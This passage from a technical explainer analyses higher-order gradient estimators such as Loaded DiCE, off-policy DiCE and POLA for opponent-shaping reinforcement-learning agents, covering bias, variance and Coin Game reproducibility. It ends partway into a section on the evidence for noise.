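Farquhar and colleagues first tested Loaded DiCE on randomly generated single-agent decision problems with five states and four actions per state. These problems are small enough to compute the true derivatives with the exact matrix formula. The researchers measured how closely estimates up to third order correlated with the true derivatives as the batch grew, for DiCE, DiCE with the 2019 baseline, and Loaded DiCE with $\tau=0$.

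All three estimators are unbiased and would converge with enough data, but Loaded DiCE converged much faster. However, it was given the exact value function in this test, the most favourable case possible. The higher-order results also cover only derivatives of the first parameter's gradient rather than every entry.

A second test, closer to real use, added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 to the true values and estimated derivatives from batches of 512 episodes, each 50 steps long. At every order of derivative, a low $\tau$ gave little variance but a large bias, and a high $\tau$ gave the reverse. A shaper with a poor model of the opponent's returns therefore can't set $\tau$ to zero to reduce variance without introducing a large bias.

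### Discounting earlier actions

Even with perfect advantages, the long score sums $G_{t-1}$ and $H_{t-1}$ remain. Loaded DiCE can shrink them with another setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of earlier actions. Write $\ell_l$ for the log-probability of the actions in round $l$ alone. The program keeps a running sum

$$w_t = \lambda w_{t-1} + \ell_t = \sum_{l=0}^{t}\lambda^{t-l}\,\ell_l$$

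and a second quantity $v_t = w_t-\ell_t$ that leaves out the current round. It then uses $\exp(w_t-\bot(w_t))-\exp(v_t-\bot(v_t))$ in place of $\square_t-\square_{t-1}$. With $\lambda=1$ this is the unbiased objective again.

First derivatives don't depend on $\lambda$ at all, because the first derivative of that difference is the score of round $t$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. The setting changes only how much higher derivatives remember. (The 2019 formula also drops the factor $\gamma^t$, a common shortcut that gives late rounds more weight than the discounted return does. The calculations here keep it.)

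At $\lambda=0$ the objective is close to an estimator that Rothfuss and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for meta-learning, called *low-variance curvature*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\square(\{a_t\})\,R_t$$

Each return is multiplied by the MagicBox of only one step's action, which removes all links to earlier actions. The first derivative is still correct, but higher derivatives are biased. Furmston and colleagues found in 2016 that the dropped terms tend to have high variance and to become small near a local optimum, which is the case for accepting this bias.

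On the random problems, lowering $\lambda$ generally reduced variance and increased bias in the second and third derivatives. In one problem, however, the third derivative behaved oddly at $\lambda=0.75$, and Farquhar and colleagues say that a steady trade-off is not guaranteed.

They then used Loaded DiCE in the inner step of MAML to train simulated cheetahs to adapt quickly to running in a given direction or at a given speed. Each update used 40 tasks with 20 trajectories per task. Keeping all past dependencies ($\lambda=1$) was too noisy in both experiments. In the speed experiment, the cheetahs learned noticeably faster with a low but non-zero $\lambda$ than with $\lambda=0$, though they ended at a similar level. A high $\tau$ also hurt performance in the direction experiment, but made little difference in the speed experiment.

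The value functions in these experiments were simple linear fits to each batch. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the unbiased setting might do better with more accurate value functions.

### What the discount does to shaping

The cheetah results might tempt someone building a shaper to set $\lambda$ near zero. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this, so the argument here is a derivation from their formula and not an experimental result. With the discount, the opponent's mixed derivative becomes

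$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{Adv}^2_t\left(g_th_t^{\top}+g_t\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^k h_{t-k}\Big)^{\!\top}+\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^k g_{t-k}\Big)h_t^{\top}\right)$$

The contribution from two actions $k$ steps apart is multiplied by $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda=0$, only the $g_th_t^{\top}$ terms remain, which pair the two agents' simultaneous moves. Tit-for-tat consists entirely of replies to earlier moves, so the estimate loses the signal for reciprocity. In the two-round game, the estimate is zero for every trajectory, as it is with an ordinary surrogate loss.

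LOLA's entire shaping term depends on the links that a low $\lambda$ removes, whereas MAML's gradient also has an identity-matrix term that does not depend on them.

Intermediate values look much better. Take the cut-down prisoner's dilemma again, where the opponent cooperates with one fixed probability and the shaper has separate parameters for replying to cooperation and to defection. Let every probability start at one half, with 150 rounds, a discount factor of 0.96 and exact advantages. The true mixed derivative for the shaper's reply to cooperation is 3.0, and the estimates work out as follows:

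| $\lambda$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation, one episode | Episodes for a standard error of half the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 13.7 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | no number is enough |

Setting $\lambda$ to one half halves the signal but reduces the noise by a factor of 11. Doubling the shaping term would restore the signal's original size. At this starting point, all of the signal comes from replies one round later, while most of the noise comes from unrelated pairs of actions many rounds apart.

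This tradeoff works well only when players reply quickly. If a player must first walk across a grid and so needs eight steps to retaliate, the link keeps 43% of its strength at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.4% at $\lambda=0.5$. Once both players reciprocate, their actions also influence each other over longer chains. The discount weakens these chains unevenly, so it changes the direction of the shaping term as well as its size. A sensible $\lambda$ would therefore depend on how long replies take in the game, and finding one would require varying $\lambda$ experimentally with the rest of LOLA held fixed.

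### Estimators as off-policy evaluation

In *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation*, Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) derive most of the methods so far from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from trajectories that an old policy produced. It reweights the data by the ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The shorter proof for DiCE used the simplest such estimate. Under mild conditions, the same argument works for any estimate that is correct on average for every policy near the current one.

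Loaded DiCE and the higher-order baseline correspond to a more refined method, the *doubly robust* estimate:

$$\hat V_t = Q(s_t,\pi) + \rho_t\,\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $Q(s_t,\pi)$ is the predicted return averaged over the new policy's actions. The formula starts from this prediction and uses the sampled data only to correct its errors. When the prediction is good, the corrections are small and add little noise. If $Q$ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to the one behind DiCE. Tang and colleagues note that practical implementations don't always match the theory exactly, because they often use other value estimates.

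The same view shows that low-variance curvature drops products of scores from two different steps. Writing each ratio as $1+(\rho_t-1)$ and multiplying out the product for a whole trajectory gives terms with one factor of the form $(\rho_t-1)$, terms with two, and so on. Low-variance curvature keeps only the terms with a single factor, each of which involves the ratio from only one step.

Tang and colleagues proposed a second-order version that keeps only terms with at most two factors. Each factor is zero when the old and new policies coincide, and a second derivative can remove at most two of them, so terms with three or more contribute nothing. The second-order version therefore gives unbiased second derivatives when the trajectories come from the current policy. It also includes the links between different steps that a shaper needs.

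The experiments used random problems with ten states and five actions. With 1,000 samples from the current policy, low-variance curvature estimated the Hessian less accurately than the second-order and doubly robust methods. When the samples came from a different policy, low-variance curvature did best with few samples, but the second-order method did better than it with more samples.

Tang and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated robots that had to adapt to new goals, using 40 tasks per update and 20 trajectories of 100 steps per task. The second-order estimate did only slightly better than low-variance curvature, and the DiCE variant generally did worst, even though it used doubly robust estimates. Tang and colleagues suggest that variance may be the main problem at these sample sizes. That makes dropping links a reasonable choice for a robot that adapts alone, but the result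 is weak evidence about agents that learn from each other's replies.

They also show that the baseline in TMAML, another method from 2019, biases the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues had described this baseline and the one from Mao and colleagues as the same partial solution. The two probably differ in some detail, because the score argument given earlier rules out such a bias in Mao and colleagues' formula.

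### Choosing an estimator for each random step

Storchastic, the library by van Krieken and colleagues, generalises in another way, by combining different estimators in one program. Its central theorem gives conditions that the programmer can check separately for each random draw. If they all hold, the derivative estimates for the whole objective are unbiased up to the chosen order.

Score-function methods with sampled baselines work for second derivatives, as does importance sampling, but several methods that work well for first derivatives fail for second ones. One of them, ARM, reduces noise by pairing each random draw with its mirror image. This relies on a symmetry of the score that the score's derivative doesn't have.

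Storchastic also lets a program try every possible action at a step and weight each result by the action's probability, instead of sampling one action. In the two-round game, trying both of the opponent's opening moves and using exact advantages for the shaper's reply removes the remaining noise, so every sample gives exactly 0.125. But the program has to simulate both branches, and the number of branches doubles with each further move it enumerates, so enumeration is practical only for a few important decisions. Enumeration also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

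### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still build on these objectives. For example, Rational Policy Gradient (2025) uses Loaded DiCE. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) proves properties of a meta-learning estimator that uses separate batches of trajectories for the inner step, the second derivative and the outer gradient. The outer batch comes from the policy after its inner step, so the estimator needs no probability ratios and avoids the variance they would add.

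LOLA-DiCE already collects its last batch after the inner step, but it computes the opponent's step and the derivative of that step, a mixed second derivative, from the same episodes. Using a separate batch for the mixed derivative would therefore be new to it. Splitting a fixed number of episodes wouldn't lower the variance by itself, because each batch would be smaller. But it would let a shaper use most of its episodes for the mixed derivative, which is the noisier of the two quantities, and it would keep the errors in the two estimates independent.

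## Bias from differentiating through a noisy learning step

LOLA-DiCE's update would still be biased even with a separate batch for every derivative. DiCE's derivatives are correct on average at any given parameters, but the program evaluates the shaper's gradient at the simulated opponent's new parameters, which come from a noisy learning step. The gradient averaged over many noisy steps generally differs from the gradient after the exact step.

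### A one-parameter example

Suppose the opponent has a single parameter $y$. An exact learning step would take it to $y'$, and a sampled step takes it to $y'+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Let $f(y)$ be the rate at which the shaper's return rises with $y$, which LOLA-DiCE multiplies by the derivative of the opponent's step. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(y'+\varepsilon) \approx f(y') + \tfrac12 f''(y')\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{N}$$

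where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the opponent's gradient estimate from one episode and $N$ is the number of episodes in the inner batch. The term with $f'$ drops out because the errors average zero, but their squares don't, so a bias remains wherever $f$ is curved. Playing more episodes in the last batch makes the estimate of $f$ more precise without removing this bias.

In the two-round game, with both probabilities at one half, the opponent's exact gradient is zero, so an exact step leaves $y$ at 0. There the shaper's return rises by 0.375 per unit of $y$. If the opponent instead takes a step of size 1 from a single sampled episode, without a baseline, it ends up far from 0 every time:

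| Simulated episode | Probability | Opponent's new $y$ | Rise in shaper's return per unit of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cooperates, then 1 cooperates | ¼ | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| 2 cooperates, then 1 defects | ¼ | −2.5 | 0.11 |
| 2 defects, then 1 defects | ½ | +2 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.16 |

The average step is correct, but the average slope is 57% too low. A logistic function is steepest at its midpoint, so an error in the step, in either direction, makes the opponent's policy less responsive. Subtracting a baseline of −4 from the opponent's return reduces the three values of $y$ to +0.5, −0.5 and 0, and reduces the bias to 3%. DiCE's original baseline is therefore useful here, even though it doesn't improve the estimate of the mixed derivative.

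LOLA-DiCE also estimates the learning step and its derivative from the same episodes, so their errors are correlated. Tang and colleagues identify this correlation as a source of bias in meta-learning too. In the table, only the second episode has a nonzero mixed derivative, and it also has the lowest slope. The shaping term therefore averages 0.013, whereas the exact step gives 0.047. Using separate episodes for the two quantities would give 0.020.

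### How the error grows with the number of steps

Liu and colleagues call the error from evaluating a curved function at noisy parameters *compositional bias*, and analyse it for any number of inner steps. Write $\theta^2_i$ for the opponent's parameters after $i$ steps, $M_i$ for the mixed derivative $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$ at those parameters, and $H_i$ for $\nabla_2\nabla_2V^2$. The shaper's exact gradient after $K$ steps is

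$$\nabla_1V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2_K) + D_K\,\nabla_2V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2_K), \qquad D_K = \eta\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} M_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{K-1}\big(I+\eta H_j\big)$$

Each $M_i$ is the shaper's direct influence on one step, and the product carries that influence through the later steps. With $K=1$ the product is empty, and the expression reduces to one-step LOLA.

Their bound on the compositional error is

$$C\,\big((1+\eta c)^K-1\big)\,\frac{\sigma}{c\sqrt N}$$

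Here $C$ limits how quickly the shaper's gradient can change with the opponent's parameters, and $c$ limits how quickly the opponent's own gradient can change. For one step the bound is $C\eta\sigma/\sqrt N$. More steps make it worse because each starts from parameters that are already wrong. If $\eta c = 0.1$, the bound for ten steps is 16 times the bound for one. (The paper's abstract shortens the dependence on steps and step size to $K\eta^K$, which is far too small when $\eta$ is small. The lemma itself gives roughly $K\eta$.)

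The bound understates how quickly the bias falls as the sample size grows. It limits the average *size* of the error, including errors that cancel over many updates. By the Taylor formula, the bias, which is the part that doesn't cancel, falls in proportion to $1/N$ when the function is smooth. Eight times as many episodes would then cut the bias by a factor of eight, but the bound by a factor of only 2.8.

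Wrong second derivatives are a separate source of bias. An error in $M_i$ affects the result from the first step, while an error in $H_i$ affects it only from the second step on but then compounds, because the formula multiplies these matrices together. Many meta-learning programs differentiate an ordinary surrogate loss and avoid this bias only because they differentiate through a single learning step and tune a quantity, such as the discount factor, that doesn't affect which trajectories occur. A shaper's policy does affect which trajectories occur, so LOLA needs DiCE even for one step. DiCE removes the bias in both matrices but not the compositional bias.

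### The prisoner's dilemma ablations

To find out which error matters most, Liu and colleagues replaced parts of LOLA-DiCE with more accurate versions. They used a stop-gradient to combine two estimates of the opponent's step:

$$\theta^{2\prime} = \bot(\theta_a) + \theta_b - \bot(\theta_b)$$

The result has the value of $\theta_a$ and the derivatives of $\theta_b$. A program can therefore combine an accurate step with noisy derivatives, or a noisy step with accurate derivatives.

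The agents looked one step ahead in games of 100 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.96, an inner step size of 0.3 and an outer step size of 0.1. Each run had 500 updates. Liu and colleagues averaged over several random seeds because they found the results highly sensitive to the seed.

LOLA-DiCE failed with 128 inner episodes but succeeded with 1,024. Replacing the sampled inner gradient with the exact one raised the correlation between the shaper's gradient and its true value from 0.7 to 1.0, yet improved the return only a little. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise in the outer gradient then becomes the main obstacle, and they found that the outer estimate also mattered a lot when the inner one was exact. But a correlation of 1.0 implies that little noise of any kind remained. Perhaps a correlation of 0.7 is already high enough to find cooperation in this game.

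When they improved the inner step and its derivative separately, both changes raised the return, but the more accurate derivative raised it more. They conclude that the variance of the second derivative is LOLA-DiCE's main problem. In their tests of MAML on small random problems, however, correcting either one helped about equally when they used a low-variance estimator and few samples.

The experiment doesn't measure compositional *bias* on its own, because a more accurate step also makes the shaper's gradient less variable from one update to the next. A rough calculation for a one-parameter opponent suggests how large the bias might be at these settings. Let the opponent cooperate half the time, and let the shaper reciprocate just enough that the opponent's average step is close to zero:

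| Inner batch | Baseline | Typical error in the opponent's new parameter | Bias in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | None | 1.7 | −34% |
| 1,024 | None | 0.6 | −8% |
| 128 | Perfect | 0.15 | −0.5% |

The experiments used a learned value function, so the compositional bias was probably between the extremes, and larger early in training. With a good baseline this bias is negligible, which fits the finding that the derivative's variance matters more.

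### Reusing old episodes with off-policy DiCE

A larger inner batch would reduce both problems, but each new episode costs simulation time. Liu and colleagues therefore let the shaper reuse episodes from earlier updates. *Off-policy DiCE* replaces the frozen probabilities in MagicBox's denominator with those under the older policies, $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\left(\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)\,\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)}{\mu^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)\,\mu^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)}\right)r_t$$

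The product evaluates to 1 for new episodes, as in ordinary DiCE, and reweights the rewards for old ones, as in off-policy evaluation. The program must store the probability of every action by both players, which it can do because it has the opponent's parameters.

The researchers used a buffer of 1,024 episodes to compare all four combinations of old and new data for the learning step and its derivative. Old data improved the return when used for the step, the derivative, or both. As before, using it only for the step changed the gradient's correlation very little.

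The weights limit how old the data can be. Suppose the old policies cooperated with probability 0.5 and the current ones cooperate with probability 0.55. Over 200 actions, the weights on the last reward vary so much that 1,024 old episodes are only about as useful as 140 new ones. If the probability has moved to 0.6, they are less useful than a single new episode. The weights on early rewards vary much less because fewer actions precede them, and discounting makes those rewards matter most. Still, Liu and colleagues warn that someone has to control by hand how much the old and current policies differ, or the reweighting will add more variance than the extra data removes.

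### Which opponent the shaper is facing

Calling the noisy step a source of bias assumes that the shaper wants the gradient against an opponent that takes the *exact* step. Real learners don't take exact steps. They update from a finite batch, and a shaper facing one should care about its average return over the noisy policies that such a learner might reach:

$$\text{expected step: } V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\eta\,\nabla_2V^2\big) \qquad \text{sampled step: } \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\,V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\eta\,\hat g(\mathcal D)\big)$$

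where $\mathcal D$ is the batch of $N$ episodes that the opponent learns from and $\hat g(\mathcal D)$ is its gradient estimate. In the exact-step objective, $N$ is only a setting in the shaper's program. In the sampled one, it is a fact about the opponent.

Changing the objective also changes which derivatives are correct, which is why *No DICE* and its later version, *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, object to using DiCE in meta-learning. Once the batch is fixed, the learner's step is an ordinary function of the data and the learner's parameters, and automatic differentiation of a surrogate loss gives the exact derivative of that function. DiCE adds a product of scores that isn't part of this derivative.

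For an opponent, the derivative of $\hat g(\mathcal D)$ with respect to $\theta^1$ is exactly zero for any given batch, the same zero that makes a surrogate loss useless for LOLA. The shaper influences a sampled learner only by making some batches more likely than others. The score-function formula turns this influence into an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_1V^1(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime}) + V^1(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime})\sum_{n=1}^{N}S^1_n\right]$$

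with the first gradient taken at fixed $\theta^{2\prime}$, the opponent's parameters after the sampled step. $S^1_n$ is the sum of the shaper's scores in the opponent's $n$th training episode. If the opponent did unusually well for the shaper after learning from a batch, the extra term makes the shaper's actions in that batch more likely. It needs no second derivatives.

The two approaches agree for small steps. Expanding $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^{2\prime})$ to first order in $\eta$ turns the extra term into $\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1$, which is LOLA's shaping term. They give different results when steps are large and noisy. In the two-round game, the correct shaping term against an opponent that takes a step of size 1 from one episode is 0.020, almost exactly what DiCE gives with separate episodes for the step and its derivative. Most of the shortfall from 0.047 is therefore an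 error only if the real opponent learns from much more data. The 0.013 from shared episodes is too low for either kind of opponent.

### The cost of the extra score term

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) derived this score term for MAML, which originally omitted it, in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*. With several learning steps, the gradient has one such term per step. In their sumo matches between simulated robots, the opponent improved from round to round on a schedule fixed by earlier training, so the agent had to adapt to the opponent's learning but could not shape it.

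The extra term gets noisier as the learner's batch size $N$ grows, because the gradient adds up a random score sum from every training episode, even though each episode's influence on the learner shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In the two-round game with 64 episodes before the step and 64 after it, the term has a standard deviation of about 9, compared with a signal of about 0.05. Subtracting the shaper's average return as a constant baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.4, whereas that of DiCE's shaping term is about 0.03. If the learner trains on 1,024 episodes instead, the standard deviation of the score term with the baseline rises to 1.2, and DiCE's falls slightly.

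A better baseline can increase the bias. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* shows that the usual advantage estimates bias the extra term, because the value of the updated policies depends on the batch that produced them. For a shaper, subtracting the expected return against this particular updated opponent would remove exactly the differences that the term is supposed to reward, so the term would average to zero. The same paper proposes multiplying the score term by a coefficient between 0 and 1 to reduce its variance. That makes sense in MAML, where other terms contain part of the learning signal. For a sampled opponent, all of the shaping signal is in the score term, so the coefficient reduces the signal along with the noise.

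### Combining both terms in Meta-MAPG

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the formula to opponents that learn from playing with the agent. Their method, Meta-MAPG, chooses a starting policy for an agent that will itself keep learning. For one learning step, with $\tau$ an episode before it and $\tau'$ one after it, the gradient is

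$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R^1(\tau')\,\nabla_1\big(\log\pi^1(\tau) + \log\pi^{1\prime}(\tau') + \log\pi^{2\prime}(\tau')\big)\Big]$$

where primes mark the updated policies. The leading term contains the agent's scores in the episodes that both agents learn from. The middle one accounts for the agent's own learning, and the last, the *peer learning* term, differentiates through the opponent's update as LOLA does. Kim and colleagues compute the peer term with DiCE.

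In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 64 episodes between updates, Meta-MAPG earned a total return of 13.77 over a sequence of updates against new opponents. Meta-PG, Al-Shedivat and colleagues' method, which has no peer term, earned 6.13. Removing the own-learning term from Meta-MAPG also lowered its return. With fewer episodes between updates, Meta-MAPG generally earned less, but still more than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to noisier learning steps, which make the opponent's future policy harder to predict and influence.

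The argument about sampled opponents implies that this formula is biased when the opponent takes a sampled step. If the step is exact, the initial scores add only noise to the shaping gradient, and the peer term contains all of the agent's influence on the opponent. If the step is sampled, a correctly summed score term already contains that influence, and adding DiCE's peer term counts it roughly twice. Meta-PG should therefore be able to shape a sampled opponent through its score term. Its low return suggests that this term is too noisy, or has too little weight, to be of much use in practice, so the DiCE term may be worth including even where it biases the gradient.

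Liu and colleagues make a similar case for the expected-step objective. They accept that the score term gives the unbiased gradient for MAML with sampled updates, but cite its variance and the better results without it. They consider the ideal objective an open question for agents like LOLA, which learn alongside the opponent in a single run. The choice matters least when the opponent takes small steps from large batches, because its sampled step is then close to the exact one. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) consider opponents that learn from small batches. They keep the score term, summed over the whole batch, and do not use the second derivative.

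## The Coin Game and recurrent policies

In the Coin Game, an agent needs a recurrent network with thousands of parameters and must walk several steps to cooperate or retaliate. LOLA succeeded there in 2017 but failed in 2022. Noise in the second derivative is one of the possible reasons for the failure.

### The 2017 result

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA-PG in the Coin Game with batches of 4,000 episodes. Each policy was a recurrent network with 32 hidden units, preceded by two convolutional layers that processed the grid. Over 10 training runs, pairs of naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA-PG agents picked up were their own colour. That share gives a joint score of 0.6 per coin, compared with 1 for full cooperation and 0 for picking up coins indiscriminately.

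The share of own-colour coins is a poor measure when it is close to 50%. In a 2026 check of another shaping method, Lee and colleagues required a share of at least 52%, and one of their two control pairs of naive learners passed with 53%. A share of 80% is far above these values.

A bigger problem is that the game's code always gave the coin to the red player when both players reached it at the same moment. According to Zhao and colleagues, bugs like this one make the original results irreproducible.

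The fault changes the players' incentives. If both players go for every coin, reach a fraction $t$ of the coins at the same time, and red wins every tie, then red scores $+t$ per coin on average and blue scores $-t$. Under a fair rule, both would score zero. Full cooperation is worth half a point per coin to each player, so red gains less from it than in the intended game and blue gains more. Red wins ties for coins of both colours, so the fault doesn't directly raise the share of own-colour coins. LOLA-PG may well have learned to reciprocate, but in a version of the game that favoured red.

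Zhao and colleagues corrected the Coin Game so that both players collect a coin they reach together. The researchers also used shorter episodes, a larger network, and LOLA-DiCE instead of LOLA-PG. They warn against comparing their LOLA results directly with those from 2017.

### Penalising changes in the policy

Zhao and colleagues attribute many of LOLA's failures to *parameterisation*, the way a program turns parameters into action probabilities. Two programs can start with identical policies and apply the same LOLA rule, yet end up with different policies if they parameterise them differently.

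The cut-down prisoner's dilemma shows how. There, LOLA's push was $-½+4\eta$ on $a$, the shaper's probability of rewarding cooperation, and $-½-4\eta$ on $b$, its probability of cooperating after a defection. Now suppose the program stores these probabilities through two weights, $c$ and $d$:

$$a = ½ + s\,c + d, \qquad b = ½ + s\,c - d$$

The weight $c$ moves both replies together, as a shared weight in a neural network might, and $d$ moves them apart. The scale $s$ is fixed. Starting from $c=d=0$, one gradient step of size $\delta$ on the weights changes the replies by

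$$\Delta a = \delta\,(-s^2+8\eta), \qquad \Delta b = \delta\,(-s^2-8\eta)$$

With $s=1$, the shaper starts to reward cooperation once $\eta$ exceeds ⅛, as before. With $s=3$, $\eta$ must exceed 9/8. The game and the starting policies are the same in both cases, but with $s=3$ the shared weight makes the general push towards defection nine times as strong.

*Proximal LOLA*, or POLA, removes this dependence by penalising changes in the policy instead of changes in the parameters. In its ideal form, the shaper solves

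$$\theta^{1\prime} = \arg\max_{\theta}\Big[V^1\big(\theta,\ \theta^{2\prime}(\theta)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}\big)\Big]$$

$$\theta^{2\prime}(\theta) = \arg\max_{\phi}\Big[V^2(\theta,\phi) - \beta_{\text{in}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\|\,\pi_{\phi}\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. In the practical versions, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over states. The coefficients $\beta_{\text{out}}$ and $\beta_{\text{in}}$ set how strongly each player is held near its old policy. The bracketed terms depend only on the policies, so if each problem has a single best policy, two programs that start with the same policies end with the same policies. Replacing both objectives with linear approximations and $D$ with the squared distance between parameters turns POLA into LOLA.

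Nobody can usually solve these two problems exactly. When the value has a formula, *outer POLA* lets the opponent take an ordinary gradient step and applies the penalty only to the shaper, which repeats its own steps until it stops moving. When the derivatives must be estimated from play, POLA-DiCE works as follows:

1. Copy the shaper's parameters.
2. Reset the simulated opponent to its current parameters and let it take $K$ inner steps, each on a new batch, using its DiCE objective minus the penalty $\beta_{\text{in}}D$.
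3. Play another batch, differentiate the shaper's DiCE objective minus $\beta_{\text{out}}D$ through the inner steps, and update the copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy has taken $M$ outer steps, and then adopt it as the new policy.

With $M=1$ and no penalties, this is LOLA-DiCE. The penalties have no effect on the first outer step or the first inner step, because $D$ is at its minimum and has zero gradient until the policy moves. With two inner steps, the opponent's penalty therefore acts only on the second. Most of the difference between the two methods is probably in the outer loop, and Zhao and colleagues found that adding outer steps mattered more than adding inner ones.

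### Two experiments with recurrent networks

Zhao and colleagues compared LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE in a prisoner's dilemma where agents see the whole history of play and in the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid. In both games the policies were gated recurrent networks with 64 hidden units. Each batch had 2,000 episodes of 50 steps, and the discount factor was 0.96. Both methods used Loaded DiCE with sampled returns and a learned baseline. The prisoner's dilemma results are averages over 10 random seeds.

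| | Full-history prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| POLA-DiCE steps | 2 inner, 200 outer | 2 inner, 200 outer |
| Inner step size, LOLA-DiCE | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Inner step size, POLA-DiCE | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Penalties $\beta_{\text{in}}$, $\beta_{\text{out}}$ | 10, 100 | 5, 150 |
| Time per seed on one GPU | 8–10 hours | About 24 hours |
| LOLA-DiCE pairs | Sometimes reciprocate, often always defect | Soon always defect, then train unstably |
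| POLA-DiCE pairs | Almost always cooperate | Score close to the maximum of ⅓ point per step |
| POLA-DiCE against a scripted defector | Mostly defects | Scores close to 0, the best possible |

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain LOLA-DiCE's results. The researchers tried eight inner step sizes in each game, other outer step sizes, and two inner steps, but none of these changes made agents reciprocate more consistently.

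POLA-DiCE also did not have much more data than LOLA-DiCE. They are compared by outer steps, and each outer step takes three batches in POLA-DiCE and two in LOLA-DiCE. But a single complete POLA-DiCE update takes 1.2 million episodes, because its 200 outer steps use 600 batches.

An agent that cooperates with its own kind and defects against a constant defector could still be exploitable by an opponent that steals only some of the time. *Best Response Shaping* reports such a weakness in POLA agents. It used tree search to approximate the best reply to fixed POLA agents in the Coin Game, and the search earned more than it would have by cooperating fully. The paper attributes this to POLA's short look-ahead, which exact derivatives would not fix: an opponent that optimises for many steps can find weaknesses that a simulation of a few steps doesn't reveal.

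### Failure without sampling noise

The clearest evidence that parameterisation matters comes from the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, where Zhao and colleagues could compute every derivative exactly. They varied the reward for cooperation through a factor $f$. If $n$ players cooperate, each receives $nf/2$, and those who cooperated pay 1. The game is a social dilemma when $f$ is between 1 and 2, and 4/3 corresponds to the usual payoffs. Each cell below gives the probability of cooperating in the opening round, then after mutual cooperation, averaged over both agents and 20 runs:

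| $f$ | LOLA, one parameter per state | LOLA, neural network | Outer POLA, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.94, 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.06 | 0.85, 1.00 |
| 1.33 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.99 |
| 1.4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.65, 0.88 | 0.76, 0.99 |
| 1.6 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.67, 0.97 | 0.87, 0.99 |

LOLA with one parameter per state learned perfect tit-for-tat at every setting. With a neural network, it almost always defected at the two lowest settings, even with the best combination of the two step sizes the researchers found. The network takes only the last round as input, so it can represent tit-for-tat, and there was no sampling noise. The failure must therefore come from how LOLA's update changes the network's weights.

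The row for 1.33 is relevant to the full-history experiment, which used the same rewards. If most runs ended close to full cooperation or full defection, an average of 0.41 after mutual cooperation means that roughly two runs in five learned to keep cooperating. LOLA-DiCE with recurrent networks also cooperated only some of the time. Noise is therefore not needed to explain that result, although a recurrent network and a longer memory could cause other problems.

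A second test used no network. Zhao and colleagues kept one parameter per state but mixed the parameters, so that raising one of them made the agent more likely to cooperate after being cheated and less likely to cooperate in every other state. An agent can still represent any policy this way, but LOLA never found tit-for-tat. At the usual payoffs, its agents learned to cooperate with probability 0.96 after being cheated and almost never otherwise. Two such agents defect from the first round, so neither is ever cheated and they never reach the state in which they would cooperate.

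The mixing probably causes this in the same way as the shared weight did in the cut-down game. When the gradient favours defection in the four ordinary states, it raises the special parameter, which further lowers cooperation in all four. Outer POLA still learned to reciprocate at most settings, though less cleanly than with unmixed parameters. It mostly failed at $f=1.1$.

POLA's network policies do not exactly match tit-for-tat either. At 1.33, they cooperated 45% of the time after being cheated, but only 2% of the time after mutual defection. A single policy with those average rates would give an opponent that always defects about one extra chance, then almost stop cooperating.

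Lee and colleagues reproduced these exact-derivative results across reward settings in 2026, using their own version of outer POLA, which matched the original code to within $10^{-9}$. They tested LOLA and POLA only in matrix games, so their study does not check the sampled Coin Game results.

### How strong the evidence for noise is

Zhao and colleagues offer two observations that point to noise, and both have other explanations.

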